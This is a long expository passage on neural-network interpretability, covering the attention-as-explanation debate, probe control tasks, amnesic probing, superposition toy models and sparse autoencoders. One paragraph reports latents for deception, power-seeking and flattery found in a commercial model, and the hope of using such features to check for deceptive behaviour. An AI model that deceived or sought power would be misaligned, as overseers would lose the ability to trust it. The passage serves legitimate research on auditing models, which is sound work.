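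Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights identify the words responsible for an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

They checked the first by ranking the words of each text by attention, then by gradient or by how much deleting each word changed the output. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For long film reviews, the average agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.44, which means the two measures put roughly 72% of word pairs in the same order. When the task was to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement was higher, between 0.5 and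 0.8 on every task.

For the second, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words and recalculated the output, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though a few words had most of the weight. They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but they found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same confident prediction that the review was negative.

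A likely reason is that the recurrent network passes information along the sentence, so the vector for "was" can contain information about "waste" a few words away. In the extreme case where every word has the same vector *h*, the weighted sum is always *h*, whatever the weights. This explanation also fits the higher agreement in the network that keeps words separate.

One exception was a network that predicted from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. Changing its attention weights did change its output, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, determine the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a gold standard, and that the network might never produce their alternative weights.

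Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on that last point. They accepted the evidence on rankings but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. They also argued that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

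In the first of several tests of their own, they gave every word the same weight and retrained the network. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found, and is 1 at best. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for sorting baseball and hockey posts. On those tasks the attention weights could hardly explain the network's success, because it did nearly as well without them. Jain and Wallace had found some of the weakest agreement on the baseball and hockey posts, so that finding is weak evidence about attention in tasks where a network needs it. For diabetes the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

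Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to imitate the original's outputs while giving words very different attention weights. This succeeded on all four tasks they tried, although the weights were usually less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had constructed. They then imposed the weights from the original and imitation networks on a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

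| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most on three tasks and came within 0.001 of the best on the fourth, so they evidently contain information about which words matter. But this does not establish that the original network made its decisions because of those words. A careful reader's underlining would also help the simple network, even though it would reveal nothing about how the original network works.

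By the end, the two pairs of researchers disagreed less about the results than about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies what caused the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that many people ask only for a plausible one, a reason that makes sense to a person, and that finding a second plausible reason does not discredit the first. They agreed that anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights should be cautious. Faithfulness is what matters for finding out what a network does, and on that question Jain and Wallace's warning largely holds for the recurrent networks they studied. But their title overstated their evidence, since they reported exceptions themselves.

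Deleting words tests faithfulness more directly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* (2021) describes how Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed words in order of importance and counted how many it took to reverse a decision. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still presents attention as a partial explanation of which laws apply to a legal case, but checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers also continue to study attention in transformers, which contain many attention mechanisms in successive layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the newer studies more often use interventions to confirm their interpretations.

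### What a probe can read and what a network uses

To work out how a language model forms the past tense, we need to find the states that carry information about tense, and a probe seems suited to finding them. If a probe trained on activations from sentences labelled past or present succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. Davies and Khakzar describe an influential argument that used probes to support a considerably stronger claim, that BERT processes language in the order of a traditional language-processing program, with surface features first, then grammar, then meaning. The evidence for this order was the layers at which probes did best on various properties.

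But a probe is itself trained, so it might learn the task without much help from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk for probes of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possibilities. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "cat" might always be number 17. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

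A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary nearly as well as parts of speech, so its accuracy was poor evidence that ELMo represents them. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common method of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

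Selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise in both tasks.

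One objection to control tasks is that the activations contain the identity of each word, which is what the control task requires, so a high control score isn't entirely the probe's doing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that trains a prompt to make the language model itself supply the part of speech. The method's control score of 74.48% made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there indicated the opposite. Instead of comparing accuracies, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

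Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, knowing it could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one network's activations with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.93% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

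Most of that information came from the word vectors the networks started with. These vectors had already been trained on a large body of text and reflected differences between forms such as "walk" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of the same type with random word vectors and trained it on the full set of sentence pairs, the tense probe's accuracy dropped from 82.48% to 61.4%. A researcher who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the task had taught the network about tense.

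In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses particular information by removing it and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions it relied on from the activation vectors. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any deletion.

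| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
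| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm to BERT's word prediction. Removing the broad part of speech did a great deal of harm, far more than deleting random directions. Removing grammatical relations cut word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but this doesn't show that BERT depends heavily on them, because deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. With so little of the vector left, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one property.

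Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property it detected, though six properties are too few to establish much. They suggested that BERT might still use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In the experiments above, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control gave 57.5%. The finding that BERT did not use phrase boundaries therefore held only for one layer and one way of running the model.

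Both kinds of test are now part of normal practice. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the removal experiment with the same overall result and proposed more precise ways to remove a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the accuracy of control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

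Researchers have also learned to design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched into a run where the model must answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early an activation came. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls.

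### Comparisons available from the start

All of these corrections could have been made earlier with existing techniques. A researcher can set a network's weights to random numbers in minutes, and could have done so when the first gradient heat maps of deep image networks appeared in 2013, five years before Adebayo and colleagues published their test. Equal attention weights, random labels for a probe and a second collection of sentences were just as easy to obtain. Each comparison removes what the explanation is supposed to be about, such as the training, the choice of neuron or the linguistic content of the labels, and checks whether the explanation disappears too.

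Some of these comparisons had already been published. Kolen found in 1994 that untrained recurrent networks produce the clusters that others had credited to learning, and Szegedy and colleagues compared neurons with random mixtures of neurons at the beginning of the period. But such comparisons did not become routine. A heat map of a bird or a list of ten questions about songs already looked like a finding, and until 2018 a paper could present one without showing what the same method produced when there was nothing to find.

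## What do the linear-representation and superposition frameworks claim, and how much of it is new?

The tests of the late 2010s weakened the case that single neurons have stable meanings, but other patterns in the activations still could. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a few directions in BERT whose meaning held across four collections of text, and Elazar and colleagues had made BERT's predictions worse by deleting particular directions. Since about 2022, mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly studied directions. Their two main claims are that networks represent features as directions, and that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. The field's most ambitious results came in 2023 and 2024 from sparse autoencoders, which find such directions automatically.

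### Arithmetic with words

Word vectors made the idea of meaningful directions popular. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and looked for the nearest word, which was "queen". They solved almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogies this way, such as "year is to years as law is to what?". This suggested that one direction leads from singular to plural and another from male to female, whatever else the words mean.

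The analogy test ("man" is to "woman" as "king" is to what?) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard procedure doesn't allow any of the three words in the question as an answer. The linguist Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest word is usually one of the three. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the result away from "king". Once "king" is ruled out, the answer is its nearest remaining neighbour, which may well be "queen" anyway. Linzen found that for some kinds of analogy, ignoring the first two words and picking the nearest neighbour of the third worked well. A high score can therefore come from similarity between words, without any consistent direction for the relationship being tested.

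Scores also depended on the choice of analogies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on the usual analogies but below 30% on a larger, more varied collection.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) put the idea into its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a layer represents *n* features, where feature *i* has a vector W_i and is present with strength x_i. The representation is linear if the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n. The direction of each vector identifies the feature, and the length along it gives the strength. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to work this way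 because each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step.

The statement "networks represent features as directions" doesn't specify how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction that Lewis Smith drew in 2024. The weak hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong hypothesis is that all of them are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have reported several, such as a circular arrangement for the days of the week. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because one good example is enough to make it true. Most practical work needs an intermediate claim, that the features relevant to its question are directions in the layer under study. Evidence about other features or another model doesn't establish this. Even so, many papers in the survey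 assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The number of new papers using the term rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which features one chooses. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used linear probes to look for the state of the board. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a non-linear representation. When Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The two players take turns, so a piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. Colour is therefore the exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the piece is "mine" or "yours". A linear probe cannot compute exclusive-or from those two features,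 and neither can a single unit. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows how someone could defend it indefinitely by answering each failure with a new choice of feature.

Kiho Park and colleagues distinguished three meanings of "represented as a direction": pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure the feature, or adding a vector to the activations changes the feature. They proved that the three agree if one measures angles in a suitable way. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only a model's last layer, and most of the interesting claims concern the middle layers. The amnesic-probing experiments had already shown that a probe can measure something in BERT that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

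### When overlap pays

At most *n* directions can be at right angles to each other in an *n*-dimensional space. A layer that stores more features than that must let some of them overlap, and overlapping features interfere with each other's readings. Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference.

The input is a list of features. Each feature x_i is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller hidden layer, *h* = W*x*, and then tries to reconstruct it as *x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*). In other words, it reads feature *i* by multiplying the entries of *h* by the matching entries of W_i and adding the products, then adding a bias. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with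 zero. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature *i*.

In a version without the ReLU, the loss has one part that shrinks as the network represents more features and another that grows as their vectors overlap. Representing more features than this network has dimensions never lowers the total loss, so it represents only the most important ones, much as principal component analysis does.

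The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit for two equally important features. The network can use the unit for the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store the first as +1 and the second as −1. If they share the unit and only one is active, the other's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so both readings are correct. Errors occur only when both are active and partly cancel. If each feature is active with probability *p*, and we leave out the biases, the average loss is *p*/3 when the network ignores the second feature and *p*²/3 when the features share the unit. Sharing therefore gives one-twentieth of the loss when features are active 5% of the time, and the same loss when they are always active.

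In a model with two hidden units and five features of varying importance, training arranged the features differently depending on their sparsity. The last column of the table can be calculated from the probabilities alone.

| Sparsity | What the network learned | Share of non-empty inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles; three ignored | 100% |
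| 80% | Four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions; one ignored | 39% |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon | 20% |

Superposition depends on features rarely being active together. In very small networks, with two features in one hidden unit or three features in two, the best arrangement switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results.

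### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, the five feature vectors have length 1 and point 72° apart. The overlap between any two is the cosine of their angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. When only feature 1 is fully active, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings on the neighbours.

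| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The vectors in the trained networks are slightly longer, which compensates for this. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a fully active feature reads about 1 and its neighbours read 0, but a feature at half strength reads less than 0.3.

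Two neighbouring features cause no trouble when active together, because each raises the other's reading by exactly as much as the bias lowers it. The error is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active. The network misses both and gives a false reading of 0.31 for feature 2, which lies between them. Their vectors add up to 0.62 times the vector for feature 2, so the two hidden units hold exactly the same values as if feature 2 alone were active at a strength of 0.62. No readout could distinguish these two inputs using the hidden layer alone. A researcher can only decide between them by assuming that the explanation with fewer active features is right, and that assumption is wrong if features 1 and 3 are the active ones.

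Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, this takes two hidden neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When given 100 sufficiently sparse features and only 40 neurons, the networks used superposition to compute absolute values for more than 40 features, and every neuron eventually responded to several features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be imperfect simulations of much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron. That would explain why a neuron in an image network responds to both cats and cars.

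*Toy Models of Superposition* called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suggested that shapes such as the pentagon were probably partly peculiar to the toy model. The evidence from real networks was indirect. For example, image networks have more polysemantic neurons in their later layers, which deal with rarer things. The paper also had no settled definition of a feature. It used a working definition, which it described as slightly circular, of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

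Polysemantic neurons turned out to be weaker evidence of superposition than they first seemed. In 2023, the same research group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained language models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but neurons still responded to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but has to split its prediction evenly among three words in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about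 0.69, so the model predicts better when the neuron responds to two unrelated contexts.

### How many features fit

A toy network with two hidden units cannot show how many features a layer of thousands could store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) answers this by separating the claim that activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors from the claim that a linear probe can read each feature back, which earlier work had treated as one. The probe for feature *i* has its own vector b_i, and its reading is the feature's true strength plus an error from every other active feature. Each error is the other feature's strength times the overlap between that feature's vector and b_i.

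If at most *k* features are active at once and each overlap is smaller than ε/*k*, the errors add up to at most ε. Directions chosen at random in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so *d* must be at least on the order of *k*². Garg and colleagues prove that about *k*² log *m* units are enough for *m* features, and that no arrangement can do much better. Doubling the total number of features therefore only slightly increases the number of units needed, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. A non-linear decoder needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units, according to 2006 results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A layer can therefore represent features as directions even when no linear probe can read them accurately.

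*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies when the toy model's reconstruction step correctly identifies which features are on, with each feature either on or off. For the best-spaced directions, the step always succeeds if no more than about √*d* features are active, which agrees with the *k*² result. If the active features are a random selection, it almost always succeeds with far more of them, up to about *d*/log *n* for *n* features, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. So a layer can read almost every combination correctly and still fail on particular ones, as the pentagon does with features 1 and 3.

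These theorems allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of units, as long as the number active at once stays fixed. If each feature instead has a fixed chance of being active, adding features means more are active at once, and Elhage and colleagues calculated that capacity then grows only in proportion to the size of the layer. In either case, the theorems establish only what a layer could store, so finding out what a trained network stores requires experiments.

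Superposition would also affect comparisons between networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that represent exactly the same features in different, randomly chosen directions. On standard measures of similarity, where 1 means identical, the expected score is roughly the number of units divided by the number of features. With 100 units and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09. In their simulations, pairs that shared only some features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the networks sharing all of them were more compressed. Superposition may also be why no unit in one of the NETtalk networks seemed to match a unit in another, although a change of directions would have the same effect without superposition.

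### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, the researchers chose the features. In a language model nobody knows them in advance, so the directions have to be inferred from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this by rewriting each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

**x̂** = **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + … + f_F(**x**)**d**_F

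Each entry, or latent, has a direction **d**_i and an activation f_i(**x**), which the encoder computes as ReLU(**w**_i · **x** + c_i). Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights **w**_i and the biases to minimize

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(**x**)‖**d**_i‖,

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active latent in proportion to its activation, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying by the length of **d**_i prevents the SAE from escaping the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

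This objective has no term for meaning or for the model's output. It rewards short descriptions, and researchers hope that the shortest ones use the model's own features. The pentagon shows how this can fail. Even with the right five directions in its dictionary, an SAE can describe the ambiguous vector either as feature 2 at 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ, or as features 1 and 3 at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the objective favours the first because its penalty is smaller, even when the second is correct.

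### The claims at their height

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, which they called features. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at a high value shifted the model's output toward Arabic. In a second transformer with different starting weights, another SAE found a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first.

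The researchers acknowledged that these examples were hand-picked, so they also tested latents more broadly. One of them scored samples of latents and neurons for how well a single explanation fitted each, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and anything over 8 was considered quite interpretable. The researchers also asked a language model to use each explanation to predict which words the latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The human result rests on one annotator from the research team and 162 latents and neurons, but latents also did better in the automated test.

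Their controls were much better than those of the earlier waves. They trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights, a comparison missing from Elman's and Sejnowski and Rosenberg's studies. Many of that SAE's latents responded to a single word, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They also pointed out that the SAE never uses the layer's effect on later computation, so sensible effects on the output are independent evidence that a latent reflects the model and not just patterns in the text.

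To measure how much the dictionary covered, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer did, so the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because recovering the rest might take many more latents. They also left open whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

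Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves the largest with about 12 million working latents.

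One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names or division by zero, in three programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. A third latent responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it, the model gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

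Templeton and colleagues called such experiments compelling evidence that their interpretations matched how the model uses these latents. The code-error latent is the strongest case, because they changed it in both directions and the results matched its label both times. Fixing the bridge latent at ten times its maximum is less informative about normal operation, since the model never reaches such values by itself. In another broad comparison with neurons, 82% of a random sample of latents had no neuron in an earlier layer whose activity correlated above 0.3 with theirs, and a language model found random latents more interpretable on average than random neurons.

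The same study found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous information. The researchers warned against reading too much into these, because a model can represent lying without telling lies. They considered their dictionary incomplete, had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations, and had trouble measuring how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and use the list to show that no deception feature takes part in certain behaviours. The 2024 dictionaries showed that an SAE can find many interpretable directions in a large model, but they fell far short of such a list.

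### What connectionists already had

The central idea is old, since Smolensky's tensor products already stored several items as a sum of vectors over the same units. Garg and colleagues illustrate their framework with vectors for "cat" and "happy" that are not at right angles. A probe can still recover each feature perfectly if it is at right angles to the other feature's vector. Smolensky used the same arithmetic for overlapping roles. The 2026 theorems add limits on how many features can fit when they are sparse.

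Van Gelder's sense of "superposition" was broader than that of Elhage and colleagues, who require more features than dimensions. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argues that the older term "distributed representation" also covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. Take sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one per object. A code with a unit for each shape and each colour needs only eight, and what a network learns about red triangles can carry over to red squares. A code that numbers the objects in binary needs only four, but no single unit stands for "red" unless the numbering happens to provide one. The eight-unit code saves units through composition, while the binary code does so by packing in more items than there are units. Arguments that distributed codes generalise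 well mostly concern composition, so they do not necessarily support superposition.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had also anticipated the role of sparsity. They said that the zones of a coarse code should be no wider than the usual distance between things present at once. Whether the code works therefore depends on how often items occur together, as it does in the toy model. They did not show that training would find such a code by itself, or explain how the best arrangement changes with sparsity and importance. Elhage and colleagues did both for small networks.

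The SAE's objective comes from sparse coding. In 1996 and 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary to describe patches of natural photographs using as few entries as possible. Their objective had one term for reconstruction error and another that penalised activity. Most entries came to represent an edge at a particular position and angle, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credits this work for the method, and Bricken and colleagues say of their formula that "this decomposition is not new". SAEs do compute the activations differently, using a single pass through an encoder, whereas Olshausen and Field searched for the best combination of entries for each image. Bricken and colleagues preferred the single pass, though it is weaker, partly because a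 more powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

The newer frameworks mostly leave out binding, the main problem Smolensky worked on, which is how to store who hit whom. In the toy model, a red triangle beside a blue square is represented as four features present together, with no record of which colour belongs to which shape. Elhage and colleagues say they do not address this question. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that older ideas about combining vectors may hold clues for current research. It warns that some vectors may serve only to link other information, as a reference number does, and would have no meaning in terms of the input. Someone searching a dictionary for recognisable concepts could overlook these vectors or dismiss them as noise.

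The scale of the search and the way researchers test its results are new. Hinton labelled six units by eye, and the probes of the 2010s could find only properties that a researcher had thought to label. An SAE produces millions of candidate directions without labels, including some nobody had thought to look for, such as one for errors in code in several programming languages. Once researchers have labelled a direction, they can change it while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Ablation dates from the 1980s, but Hinton reported no such test of his six units.

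## How have these frameworks held up under test?

An SAE always returns a dictionary, whatever activations it receives. By 2024 researchers had used such dictionaries to find many directions that people could label, and some that changed a model's behaviour as the label implied. But a few good examples don't rule out other problems. A latent might fail to activate in cases its label covers, disappear when the SAE is retrained, or appear even in an untrained network. Researchers have since checked for all of these problems, and have also tested the more basic claim that features are directions.

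### The latent that missed "short"

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger SAE, one of them for digits. This "feature splitting" does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a variant that is much harder to notice.

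"A is for Absorption" tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on spelling, because nobody disputes which letter a word starts with. One of the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its small language model Gemma 2 2B has a latent that responds to words starting with S. As a classifier for those words, it has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't respond to "short", although the model can name that word's first letter and a linear probe finds the S in the same activations.

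A different latent responds to "short" in its various forms, and its direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction. This component is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so the two contribute roughly the same amount along the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction before ablating it, the ablation made little difference.

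They called this feature absorption, and the SAE's training objective explains it. Suppose the vectors for "starts with S" and "short" have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE can represent the word "short" with two latents, each at an activation of 1, with a total penalty of 2λ. It can also learn one latent that points along the sum of the two vectors. The sum has length √2, so this latent reconstructs the activation perfectly with a penalty of about 1.41λ, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays off. In a toy model with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a latent for "the second without the first".

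Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in SAEs with larger or sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over. Most researchers look at the examples that activate a latent most strongly, which cannot reveal the problem because those examples exclude the cases where the latent fails to activate.

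### No single dictionary

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They tested SAEs mainly on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model small enough for repeated experiments.

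To test completeness, they compared an SAE of 768 latents with one of 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43%) had no close match in the smaller one (cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent there). One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. The other latents in the larger SAE mostly repeated or refined what the smaller one already had. New latents kept appearing as they doubled the SAE's size, up to 12,288 latents.

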